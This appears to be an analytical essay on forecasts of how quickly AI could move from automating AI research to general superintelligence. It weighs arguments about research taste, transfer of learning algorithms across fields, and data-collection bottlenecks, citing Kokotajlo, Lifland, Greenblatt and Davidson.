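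The main reply is right about AI research, where a company can often learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Newman objected that AI research also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests and many other activities. Better choices in one, he said, don't always make up for slowness in another. He gave the example of 200 activities, 10 of which AI does no better than people. If those 10 take up 1% of the work, he said, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

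Another commenter replied that an AI no better than a person at those 10 activities could still do them 30 times as fast, which raises the limit to 3,000. Newman answered that speed doesn't help when the AI isn't competent at all, and gave an example from the last step: if AIs are bad at judging business plans, it may be hard to train them to run a business without relying on people to judge the plans.

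In his follow-up, Newman withdrew the original form of his objection because the comments had persuaded him that the forecast defines its AI researchers very broadly. A superhuman AI researcher must be able to do everything involved in making better AI models, so by definition it can help with every essential research task. One commenter thought that such an AI would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision.

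The broad definition makes half a jump for breadth more plausible, because the AI already has most of that breadth before the last step begins. But as Newman pointed out, developers then have to build an AI that is close to superhuman at everything before they have a superhuman AI researcher to help them. This makes the earlier steps harder, and AI speeds those steps up much less than the last one. Work that takes a day at a multiplier of 250 takes 50 days at a superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.

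Newman continued to doubt that such large speed-ups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, human experts and real-world data. He expected fields such as health care to need their own ways of generating data and judging results, probably with help from their experts. The multiplier doesn't clearly cover this kind of work. When Newman asked which activities it included, a forecaster replied under his first post that it covers what researchers and engineers do to improve AI's research abilities, and that data collection "feels like it should be treated separately". But in the last step, the forecast divides all 95 human-only years by the same multiplier, including any time people would spend collecting data.

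If even 1% of the 95 years were spent waiting for something AI can't speed up, such as patients recovering from an operation, the wait alone would last more than eleven months. Synthetic data might remove some of the waiting, but it wouldn't raise the multiplier, because under the forecast's definition the human-only team can also use AI to generate synthetic data. Any benefit should already be included in the 95 years.

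The best reply to this came from a commenter who compared AI research with the invention of the aeroplane. Evolution takes millions of years to produce a new kind of flying animal, but people built aeroplanes using methods that gave results within years, not by speeding up evolution. An AI might similarly avoid any method that involves months of waiting, even one that human researchers would have used. Another commenter thought that AI could become superhuman at creative writing using only what is already on the internet.

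This reply is convincing wherever a faster method exists. An AI learning to write better novels can study millions of existing ones, and one designing a better learning algorithm can test its ideas on small models in minutes. But if nobody has performed a particular operation before, the only way to find out whether it still helps patients after five years may be to perform it and wait.

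## Later forecasts, and the dispute over which ability comes first

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project stopped estimating the last step in human-only years. Its new AI Futures Model simulates how good AI becomes at AI research, then converts that research ability into general ability. This conversion, which the project describes as very rough, replaces the half-jump that AI 2027 allowed for breadth.

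### From research ability to general ability

The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its software. As effective compute grows, AIs gain research taste, so they choose more informative experiments. These experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute again.

The model measures taste as a multiple of the median human researcher's. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment. The model extrapolates this human pattern well beyond the best human, and its AIs gain a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. An AI at 9.3 standard deviations, the level of a superintelligent AI researcher, gets about 50 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher (3.7³).

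The conversion's unit is the gap between the median researcher and the best one, which is half of one AI 2027 jump. The user sets how many of these gaps above a superhuman AI researcher an AI must be to count as TED-AI. If the number is one, AI in the model matches the best doctors and lawyers when its taste in AI experiments is 3.7 times as good as the best human's. The simulation does not represent medicine or law, or how the AI learned them.

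One such distance is also what AI 2027 allowed for breadth, but it takes far more work in the new model. Lifland's median settings from December 2025 imply that taste rises with effective compute to the power 0.248, and that total research effort must rise with software efficiency to the power 0.315. The rest of this calculation follows from those two numbers, and Lifland hasn't published it himself:

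3.7^(1/0.248) ≈ 195, and 195^0.315 ≈ 5.3

Effective compute therefore has to grow about 195-fold to cover the distance. If all of that growth comes from better software, total research effort has to grow about 5.3-fold, compared with 1.5-fold in AI 2027.

This difference also determines whether research speeds up on its own. In AI 2027, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes about 20% longer if only taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 under the new one. In practice, extra chips and better coding shorten the 45 months. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before even if only taste improves.

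According to notes by an outside reader who discussed the model with its builders, the time from automated coding to general superintelligence depends most on how quickly AIs gain research taste. The reader also lists six other settings that could stretch that time beyond six and a half years, starting with the conversion to general ability. The conversion is therefore one of the more influential numbers in the model, but it is also among those with the least evidence behind them.

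The same reader had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. The AI Futures Project has a survey of 12 people that roughly supports the pattern within the human range, but people who have only worked with human researchers can't say much about ability beyond that range.

Another commenter questioned whether taste is a general capacity. On this view, researchers develop taste from particular experiments, and it loses value as the field moves on to questions those experiments didn't cover. If that's right, excellent taste in machine-learning experiments may be a poor predictor of taste in drug trials, and no single conversion number would be correct for every field.

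Using one number also implies that AI masters all fields at the same time. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of mastering each of 20 fields within a year of automating AI research. If success in every field depends on the same general ability, the chance of mastering all 20 is also 90%. If each field has its own unrelated obstacles, the chance is only about 12%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, because a more capable AI should learn most things faster, but some obstacles are unrelated, such as a shortage of surgical records and a shortage of court records. The TED-AI test reduces the problem because an AI can pass it while failing at 5% of remote jobs.

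### Five years in the model, two in the forecasters' judgement

The new forecasts start from an **automated coder**, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a less demanding standard than AI 2027's superhuman coder, because the AI only has to replace the engineers and doesn't need to be thirty times as fast.

With Lifland's settings, the model's median time from automated coder to general superintelligence is about five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo both gave shorter medians of their own, two years and one and a half years respectively. Lifland raised the model's probability of reaching general superintelligence within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%, but raised the one-year probability only from 26% to 30%.

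His main reason is that the model leaves out AI designing chips, building chip factories and taking over work in the wider economy. He thinks these have longer lead times than software research but might still make a substantial difference within a year. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips.

This argument differs from the one in AI 2027, where the last step was over before the robots arrived. AIs that had spread through the economy would work in hospitals and law firms and see some of the results that AI research doesn't produce. Someone who thinks general superintelligence needs data from outside AI research could therefore accept Lifland's two years more easily than AI 2027's two months.

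The model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, as Lifland explains on the AI Futures Project's blog. In effect, it assumes that whenever AI researchers find a better training method, the data improves too. This is a reasonable approximation for coding, because a company can generate programs and run tests on them. It is much less reasonable for research on a rare disease, because a better algorithm doesn't provide more patients to study.

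Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen his forecast "a bit", at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. In December 2025, he moved his median date for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 because of this and the risk of unknown mistakes. But he made this correction to the period before automated coding, when the most important data is easiest to get. His net adjustment shortened the period after it, which contains the last step, because he gave more weight to chips and economic automation than to unknown limitations, which he thinks would slow that period too.

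Kokotajlo also trusts the model's forecast of takeoff speed less than its forecast of when coding will be automated. At the end of 2025, he expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge in 2026, and he thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the model's parameters.

### The forecasts in 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

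The new evidence was almost all about coding. The length of coding task that AI could complete had grown faster than the forecasters expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom they respect also stood by their predictions that automated AI research would come soon.

None of this is direct evidence about law or medicine, yet the date for matching top experts in those fields moved by about as much as the date for coding. This is because the forecasters assume that general ability arrives a certain amount of time after research ability, so evidence of faster progress in coding brings all the dates forward. Lifland used a similar method in April 2025, before the new model existed, when he added a year to his median for a superhuman coder to get his median for TED-AI.

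A second update, in mid-2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier and made takeoff somewhat slower. In the AI Futures Project's earlier model, a software discovery improved the AIs immediately, but a company has to train a model with the new method before it benefits. The revised model simulates that training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the last step, if an AI researcher discovers a far better way to learn medicine, only its successor, trained with that method, becomes a better doctor.

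The same update raised Lifland's estimate of how quickly AIs gain research taste from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. He based this on unpublished work by P-Zero Research, a group that tests the research taste of AI models. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. In a comment on the April update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that this setting was their biggest source of disagreement about takeoff. Replacing Kokotajlo's rate with Lifland's, and changing nothing else, increased the time between automated coder and general superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

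| Estimate | Automated coder to general superintelligence |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings, December 2025 | About 5 years |
| Lifland's own median | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's own median | 1.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's settings, April 2026 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's settings with Lifland's rate for research taste | 1.75 years |

Brendan Halstead, who joined the two as a forecaster in the mid-2026 update, handled the model's omissions differently. In each simulation, he capped the time from automated coder to TED-AI, with equal chances of a two-year, five-year, ten-year or no cap, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months, in case research involves delays the model leaves out. These numbers are guesses, but the minimum directly addresses the kind of objection Newman raised about AI 2027.

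Lifland told AXRP that his median time from automated coder to general superintelligence was two years, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a bit more. He put an automated coder in 2032, TED-AI in 2035 or perhaps 2034, and general superintelligence in 2036. Those dates match his position before the April update and were already old when the interview came out in August 2026, so the intervals are more useful. TED-AI comes 1.25 years into the two, which leaves roughly nine months for AI to go from matching the best experts to far surpassing them, though subtracting medians is only approximately right. He expected this last part to take longer without a software intelligence explosion.

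### Whether AI research comes before other work

All of these forecasts assume that AI will master AI research before most other things. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shares that assumption but expects more work to remain afterwards. A TED-AI could, by definition, automate AI research if cost were no object. But an AI could do all of a company's research and still be worse than people at something the research doesn't require, such as vision, to use Greenblatt's example. To reach TED-AI, developers would have to fix all or nearly all of these weaknesses.

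A commenter on the April update raised a more specific case, asking whether TED-AI would really equal an expert mechanical engineer. Such an engineer can design an assembly with hundreds of moving parts that a factory can make and that works once built. This is remote, cognitive work, so it falls within the definition. But a language model could discover a better training method without having to picture how two gears mesh.

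Greenblatt's forecasts suggest a gap of a year or more. In comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he put his median for full automation of AI research at about early 2031, but warned that his views weren't very stable. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, an outside summary of his April forecast, lists his median for TED-AI as mid-2032. It also lists his probabilities for the end of 2028 as 30% for automated research and 19% for TED-AI. If TED-AI always includes the ability to do AI research, these figures imply that, if research is automated by the end of 2028, he sees more than a one-in-three chance that AI will still fall short of top experts in other fields at that point.

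Erdil and Barnett object to AI 2027 by arguing that AI research will be automated after most other work, not before it, because it requires such a broad range of skills. An AI researcher has to plan for months, notice when a result looks wrong, persuade colleagues and decide what is worth knowing. An AI that could do all that could probably already do most office jobs.

If they are right, the last step could be very short, but it would be much less dramatic than in AI 2027. AI would have spent years becoming good at accountancy, law and engineering before it took over AI research. Companies in those fields would have supplied data, and the world would have had time to notice what was happening. The last step would only take AI from doing this work well to doing it far better than any person.

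Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply rested on incentives, easy data and the absence of physical work, and what has happened since supports a good deal of it. Coding, the largest part of AI research that doesn't require much judgement, did come early. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 AI could complete half of a certain class of software tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. These were tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI to handle tasks of this kind that were about 4 times as long as those in METR's standard test collection, and the real factor looked more like 20. (METR is a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete.)

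He attributes the difference to whether the work can be checked. When an AI can test its own work, the company can train it on the results, and the AI can keep correcting its mistakes as it works. Even poor decisions do little harm if the tests catch them.

But Greenblatt doubts that much present AI research is like this. Experiments are often expensive, and people need judgement to choose them and interpret the results. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, the AIs could handle straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks, but their biggest weakness was judgement. On a harder AI research task, where earlier work had already found most of the easy improvements, they made a few days' to just over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and weren't good at finding ideas.

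AI systems' judgement has improved since early 2026. Halstead reported in the mid-2026 update that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was on a par with expert humans in research taste in P-Zero's preliminary results. The comparison covered tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't establish how good the model is at deciding which problems deserve a year of work. Still, the result should have surprised a forecaster who expected AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it matched experts in research taste.

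The evidence so far therefore favours Kokotajlo and Lifland on coding and, more tentatively, on research taste. It doesn't yet refute Erdil and Barnett, because their claim is about the whole job of AI research, and AI companies still employ human researchers. The next few years should provide a fair test. Erdil and Barnett will have been wrong about the order if AI takes over that whole job while people still do most other office work.

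Greenblatt's account also suggests that comparing tasks may predict the order better than comparing professions. Easy checking helps AI with tasks in any profession, and both AI research and accountancy include some tasks that a computer can check in seconds and others that take a year to judge. On that view, AI would master the easily checked tasks in many professions at about the same time, then struggle with the rest, including those in AI research. AI research would still have an advantage because its slow tasks are mostly held up by the need for chips, which the company owns.

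Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply makes the last step harder to support, though. If AI becomes good at AI research early because companies trained it with unusually good data for that work, then it has had less of the training it needs for other work. AI 2027's forecast requires the ability to do AI research to arrive early and to bring most other skills with it. That can happen if training on AI research teaches skills that are useful everywhere, but the early success of coding agents isn't by itself evidence that it does.

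Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that taste doesn't currently carry over well between fields. Where companies haven't done much reinforcement learning, he thinks improvement comes mostly from initial training on large amounts of text, which advances perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If that remained true of a superintelligent AI researcher, its medical judgement could lag years behind its judgement about AI experiments. Kokotajlo would answer that it needn't remain true, since he expects new methods of learning soon after AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically.

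### Other routes to superintelligence

AI could also reach general superintelligence without first becoming skilled at AI research. Genewein and colleagues set out four possible pathways from AGI to superintelligence, and frictions that could slow them. According to *Grounded Scaling* (2026), the pathways include scaling up computing power, model size and training data; a paradigm shift, in which a new kind of system replaces or extends today's neural networks; and recursive self-improvement, in which models change their own training, data or design.

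AI 2027's last step combines the second and third of these, because its AI researchers improve themselves by finding better ways to learn. It can't rely much on scaling, since two months is too short to build many new chips or collect much new data from hospitals. A slower forecast such as Lifland's can use all three, which makes it less vulnerable to any one friction. More chips can keep progress going if self-improvement runs out of easy discoveries, and companies have time to collect medical data if AI researchers lack it.

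*Grounded Scaling* describes a difficulty that affects all of these routes. It argues that the environment where an AI trains and works matters separately from the algorithm, and that AI agents need deterministic environments, where the same action always has the same result. A program that fails a test will fail it again if nothing changes, so an AI can change one line and see whether that was the cause. A lawyer who loses a case can't try it again before the same jury with a different closing speech. A better learning algorithm would help an AI in both settings, but in court it would have to learn from single attempts whose outcomes depend partly on luck.

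## The argument that a better way of learning carries over to every field

An AI that had studied nothing but AI research could still become a good lawyer quickly if it first invented a much better way of learning. Tom Davidson, whose economic model Kokotajlo and Lifland adapted, makes this case in a paper on data bottlenecks published in September 2026 by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He expects automated AI research to find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people. He argues that such an algorithm would work in fields where nobody has tried it, even though trained models transfer badly to new fields. AI would then need only about as much real-world data as a human learner. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

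Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more of a kind of data it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles, which is a shortage of quantity. It may have only moderately good examples of a skill, such as sketchy solutions to hard maths problems, which is a shortage of quality. Or its data may not show the skill at all, which is a shortage of **data coverage**. For example, finished spreadsheets don't show how an analyst built them.

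Davidson expects the problem after a software intelligence explosion to be gaps in the AI's training. The company will have trained it on AI research, related subjects such as maths and cybersecurity, and general skills such as using a computer, but not on the details of most jobs. So he agrees with AI 2027's critics that the AI couldn't yet do most work. He forecasts that it will take a year for AI to do most jobs about as well as people. That is an easier goal than general superintelligence, and a year is much longer than the month in AI 2027's story.

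### What carries over from one field to another

Davidson infers from three cases that a learning algorithm developed in one field will usually work in others, unless it looks highly specialised. AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that learned chess by playing against itself, can learn Go in the same way, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it to do string theory.

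Few people dispute that trained models transfer what they learn poorly to new tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the policy researcher Tom Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise, and he points to how companies train them. At Mechanize, a firm that builds reinforcement-learning environments, an engineer spends about a week on each environment, which is meant to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now if practice at one task improved many others. He sees no reason for the pattern to end once AI can do AI research.

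Davidson can accept all of this because he proposes that the trained AI researcher design a learning algorithm, not work in a hospital. A model using that algorithm would then learn medicine.

Experiments on computer games give his distinction some support. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, had a machine discover a learning rule instead of writing one by hand. They ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment, with one neural network that determined how every agent changed in response to its experience. They repeatedly adjusted this network so that the agents learned better. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games also worked well in unfamiliar games with very different images and controls, and using more varied games for discovery produced better rules.

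In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of standard learning algorithms, which is closer to what an AI researcher would do. They took four of the resulting programs, each developed on one simulated movement task, and tested each on eight others. Three beat the standard algorithm on six or seven of the eight tasks. The fourth did so on only two, which Li and colleagues attribute to fixed step counts that the language model had written into the code.

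Learning algorithms often contain details like these. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, moving a reinforcement-learning algorithm from video games to robots takes substantial effort and expertise, because someone has to readjust its settings. The paper presents Dreamer, an algorithm meant to master new fields without such changes. An automated AI researcher could also readjust the settings itself, but it would need some access to the new task to find out what to adjust.

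AlphaZero and the Transformer show that an algorithm can work in a new field when it has plenty of data there. AlphaZero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. A Transformer learned to label pictures by training on a huge number of them. Davidson needs a stronger result, that an algorithm able to learn coding from very little data will also learn surgery from very little data. That doesn't automatically follow, because a learner can manage with few examples only if it makes good guesses about everything they leave out, and a way of guessing that works well for code might work badly for patients.

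### Whether the human brain is a fair precedent

People are the best evidence that sample efficiency itself can carry over from one field to another. The same person can learn to drive, program and run a shop with a modest amount of practice at each.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects the objection that evolution did most of the training in advance. He argues that the genome doesn't have room for that much learned knowledge, since it holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading AI model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue. He also doubts that people owe their intelligence to how much they see and hear, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If he is right, the human advantage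 is mostly in the learning algorithm, which is the kind of thing an AI researcher might discover.

But people are a precedent for transfer in the opposite direction. Human brains evolved from those of animals that had bodies, rarely got to repeat a situation exactly, and often died of their mistakes, yet humans can do mathematics. An AI researcher would develop its algorithm mostly on mathematics and code, and Davidson's argument requires that algorithm to work with patients, customers and machinery. Going from a messy setting to a tidy one may well be easier than the reverse. Davidson answers that AI companies are in a much stronger position than evolution, which did not select brains for abstract mathematics. A company would be aiming for transfer to the physical world, and could measure the results and try again.

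Culture also weakens the precedent. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone worked on string theory, which became possible only after many generations had passed on writing, mathematics and physics. Those generations also adapted each subject to human learners by keeping the notation and teaching methods that students could follow. People can do modern jobs partly because they invented jobs that humans can learn. A different kind of learner might find some of those jobs much harder.

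AI does inherit much of human culture by training on what people have written, and it can already do some of the work that used to require years of training. Rousse and Scapini, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, describe how novices can use AI to produce work that once took a long apprenticeship. But AI gets much less of the teaching itself. A trainee surgeon spends years operating beside someone who stops mistakes as they happen and explains them, and little of that is written down. If AI needs only as much data as a human learner, we should count the data from the whole apprenticeship, not just from the months an experienced surgeon takes to learn one more operation.

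### Finding an algorithm as efficient as people

Leading AI models learn from far more language than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Forethought similarly estimates that models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes.

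Bigger models need less data, but size alone can't close this gap. A standard formula, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, describes a model's prediction error in terms of its size *N* and its amount of training data *D*, where *E*, *A* and *B* are constants:

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

If a company divides its computing power optimally between model size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model would remove the size term. The data term could then grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error, so the company could use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

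Davidson would agree that AI needs something new, and he describes four routes to it. The most direct is a better algorithm for training models from scratch. Humans are proof that such an algorithm can exist, but he isn't sure AI would match them this way, because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. If AI falls short, an explosion would also let companies use many AI researchers in parallel to search for new kinds of learning system.

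Another route is in-context learning, where a model learns from what it has seen during the current session without changing its weights. Models already learn far more from each example this way than in training. For longer tasks, Davidson thinks a model would need to store its internal "thoughts" as it works, instead of a list of words.

His remaining route is synthetic data, which the AI makes from a small amount of real experience. Patel's example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* is EfficientZero. Given two hours to learn an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a person given the same time, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. A model could likewise build its own simulation of a job and practise in it, which Patel calls "dreaming". He considers this much more speculative, since a workplace is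 harder to simulate than an Atari game.

Davidson distinguishes models from algorithms but acknowledges that in-context learning falls somewhere in between. It is a way of learning, but it is also a skill that a particular trained model has picked up, so it might transfer as badly as other trained skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that a model trained on short sessions may get worse when people use it in long ones, which is a hint of this problem.

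Long sessions also use a lot of memory. According to a calculation from Dwarkesh Podcast, Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in a session, about 35 million times the 0.075 bits it stores for every token it saw in training. An AI that spent six months in a job would therefore need a way to move what it had learned into the model. Patel describes one method, on-policy self-distillation, in which a company trains the original model to make the same predictions as the experienced one. He thinks AI could be learning on the job this way by the end of 2027. His view on this point is fairly close to Davidson's, except that Patel expects most of the improvement to come from AI already at work across the economy.

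Reed is less hopeful about all of these routes. He argues that past gains in efficiency seem to have come mostly from better data, and that improvements in algorithms alone have a weak record. Davidson accepts that data may explain a large part of the gains. The source of the gains matters because more AI researchers would produce more ideas for algorithms, but not more medical records. Training old and new algorithms on the same data could partly settle the question, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments that would isolate the role of data.

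#### Two ways that data could slow the explosion

Davidson expects data problems to slow AI research itself. AI will first match human researchers partly by learning from millions of human posts about today's methods and billions of lines of human code. When AI invents a new method, no human will have written about it. A few papers by the inventor won't be enough for a model that learns slowly, so AI will have to produce a large and varied literature on the method. Davidson calls this extra work the paradigm tax.

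The other difficulty starts when AI's work becomes better than any person's. Until then, a company can improve its training data by hiring better experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI. After that, AI has to make better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers it can check.

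Davidson thinks these difficulties slow each stage of progress, but that progress still accelerates. A stage that would have taken four months might take six, and the next might take six weeks instead of one month. He would be surprised if the difficulties made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a more serious possibility. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so AI that learns slowly from new results might be unable to sustain an explosion. It would then need human-level sample efficiency before the explosion that was supposed to produce it. Reed raises a similar doubt in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer. He says that inventing new paradigms is probably the very thing an automated researcher would be worse at. Davidson answers that in the early stages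 people would keep doing the parts of research that have little data, while AI worked on sample efficiency.

This problem has more effect on whether the last step begins than on how long it takes. By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher has far better research taste than any person, so it must already have found some way to keep up with its own discoveries.

#### Choosing an algorithm without leaving the data centre

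Davidson suggests that AI researchers develop an algorithm on one group of digital tasks, such as coding and maths, and then test it on very different ones, such as playing the online game World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software and convoluted government computer systems. They would also test it on a few real-world tasks, and keep revising it until it did well on all of them. He argues that an algorithm that could handle such different digital tasks would probably handle real-world work as well.

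This test is sensible and much better than anything evolution had. But an AI can usually restart a digital task and see the result quickly, and an algorithm could come to depend on that. A lawyer can't do either with a court case. The researchers could make the test harder by allowing only one attempt at each task and delaying the result. They would also need many tests to tell a good algorithm from a lucky one. When Li and colleagues ran the same evolved program three times on a simulated robot task, changing only the random starting point, it scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

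Reed doubts that a company could develop an ideal learning algorithm without a varied enough set of real problems, or that scores inside a data centre can substitute for success outside it. One alternative is to generate varied problems artificially. *GREMLIN* (2026) reports an attempt to discover a learning rule using sixteen environments made from random neural networks instead of games that people designed. It is unclear whether longer training would produce a competitive rule.

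### Recording work that nobody has written down

Improving a learning algorithm's sample efficiency a hundredfold or a thousandfold doesn't help if there is no relevant data to learn from. Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. He compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text programmers produce is the work itself. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no website stores the steps of raising money for a start-up the way GitHub stores programmers' code.

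Reed asks how quickly AI would have learned to code if the internet had never existed. He guesses it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks today are like coding without the internet.

Zero is probably too low, though. A medical student learns a lot from textbooks, and a very efficient learner might get more out of them than any student does. But it couldn't use them to learn the parts of the job that nobody has thought to write down, or that experts do but can't explain.

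Patel reports that each skill currently requires hundreds of experts, who write example answers and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. Companies that organise this work advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic merger papers and write market research. The example answers are needed partly because a model learns nothing from reinforcement learning on a task if it never succeeds, and the examples get it to succeed sometimes.

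Transformer presents this as a prediction that AI will need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. That is hard to dispute for current models, but applying it to the last step assumes that AI researchers won't find a much more efficient algorithm. Dwarkesh Podcast leaves open whether they will.

Reed's argument about missing data doesn't depend on the algorithm, so Davidson answers it differently, by proposing to create the data. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That would give 4,000 months of experience, or about 300 years, compared with perhaps 40 years in one person's career. The recordings wouldn't have to be clean, since people also learn from messy experience.

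The total is large, but it consists of a thousand short periods. Recordings of 1,000 surgeons would show many operations but not how any of the patients were doing five years later. Recordings of teachers from April to July wouldn't show the start of a school year. Older hospital and school records could fill some of these gaps, though they would rarely show what the surgeon or teacher did. Davidson also expects slower progress with skills specific to one role, where AI would have to shadow the one person in that role.

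The cameras would also record only what people can already do. To become far better than the best surgeon, an AI would have to work out improvements that no recording shows and find out whether they help. It might find some by combining the best habits of a thousand surgeons, but for the rest it would need to try new techniques and see the results.

Reed expects the recording alone to take more than four months. He told Transformer to imagine every employee of TSMC, the chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering AI's questions. He suspects that AI would need months of this just to get started, that the first round wouldn't work, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He thinks such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement-learning environments for AI companies, says that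 recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for today's methods. He adds that experts are scarce, with "only so many top red teamers in the world" (people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses).

A better algorithm would help with McIntyre's first problem but not with the number of experts needed. Davidson talks about thousands of specialised fields, and 1,000 people in each would mean millions of people wearing cameras.

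### Whether firms would share their data

Davidson is more worried that organisations will refuse to let AI companies train on their data. A law firm's records may be much of what sets it apart from other firms. If an AI company trains on them and then sells the AI to everyone, the law firm loses that advantage. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

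Davidson doesn't think firms would keep their records private for long. An AI trained on many firms' records could create far more value across the economy than any of the firms earns from keeping them private, so the AI company could offer a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps paying in the AI company's shares. But he gives an example of how such a deal could fail even when everyone would gain from it.

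Three companies make the bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the company that held out is the scarce supplier and takes $4 of the $5. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before, so no pair wants to sell. An agreement among all three is unstable too, because at least one of them must get $3 or less of the $9, and that company could get $4 by refusing. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. The companies could avoid the problem by agreeing to sell together and split the money equally, if they trusted each other to keep to it.

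Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, where an AI company trains an AI on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, though the AI learns more slowly than it would from many firms at once. These deals might still fail if firms distrust the AI company, employees resist being replaced, or laws restrict the use of customers' data. Davidson thinks the legal obstacles are fairly weak, since companies already store sensitive data with cloud providers, and a firm could have the training done on its own computers. He expects that in competitive industries, the first firm that adopts such an AI will put heavy pressure on the rest.

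This reply is a better argument that AI will automate work than that it will reach general superintelligence. Exclusive deals with a thousand firms would produce a thousand AIs, each good at one firm's business, and no single AI would be allowed to combine what they had all learned. The forecast also covers only competitive industries. Courts, armies, tax offices and many hospitals don't lose customers to a rival that adopts AI first, yet their work is part of "every cognitive task".

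Reed thinks organisations with such records have far more power than they realise and should use it, as he says Ukraine is doing. He also thinks an AI company might avoid the negotiation by going into business itself, taking over one industry at a time and learning from its own customers. Building those businesses would take time and money.

### Adding data collection to the 58 days

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the last step is 58 days. A progress multiplier shortens the research in those 58 days, but four months of shifts by 1,000 nurses still take four months. The table assumes that the company starts collecting data only when the last step begins, and that it must do the research and the collection one after the other. It uses 122 days for four months, and also includes a full year, which is Davidson's limit for most work in competitive industries.

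| Data collection | Research | Total | Share spent collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 days | 58 days | 0% |
| Four months | 58 days | 180 days | 68% |
| Four months | 29 days (twice as fast) | 151 days | 81% |
| Four months | 116 days (half as fast) | 238 days | 51% |
| One year | 58 days | 423 days | 86% |
| One year | 29 days (twice as fast) | 394 days | 93% |
| One year | 116 days (half as fast) | 481 days | 76% |

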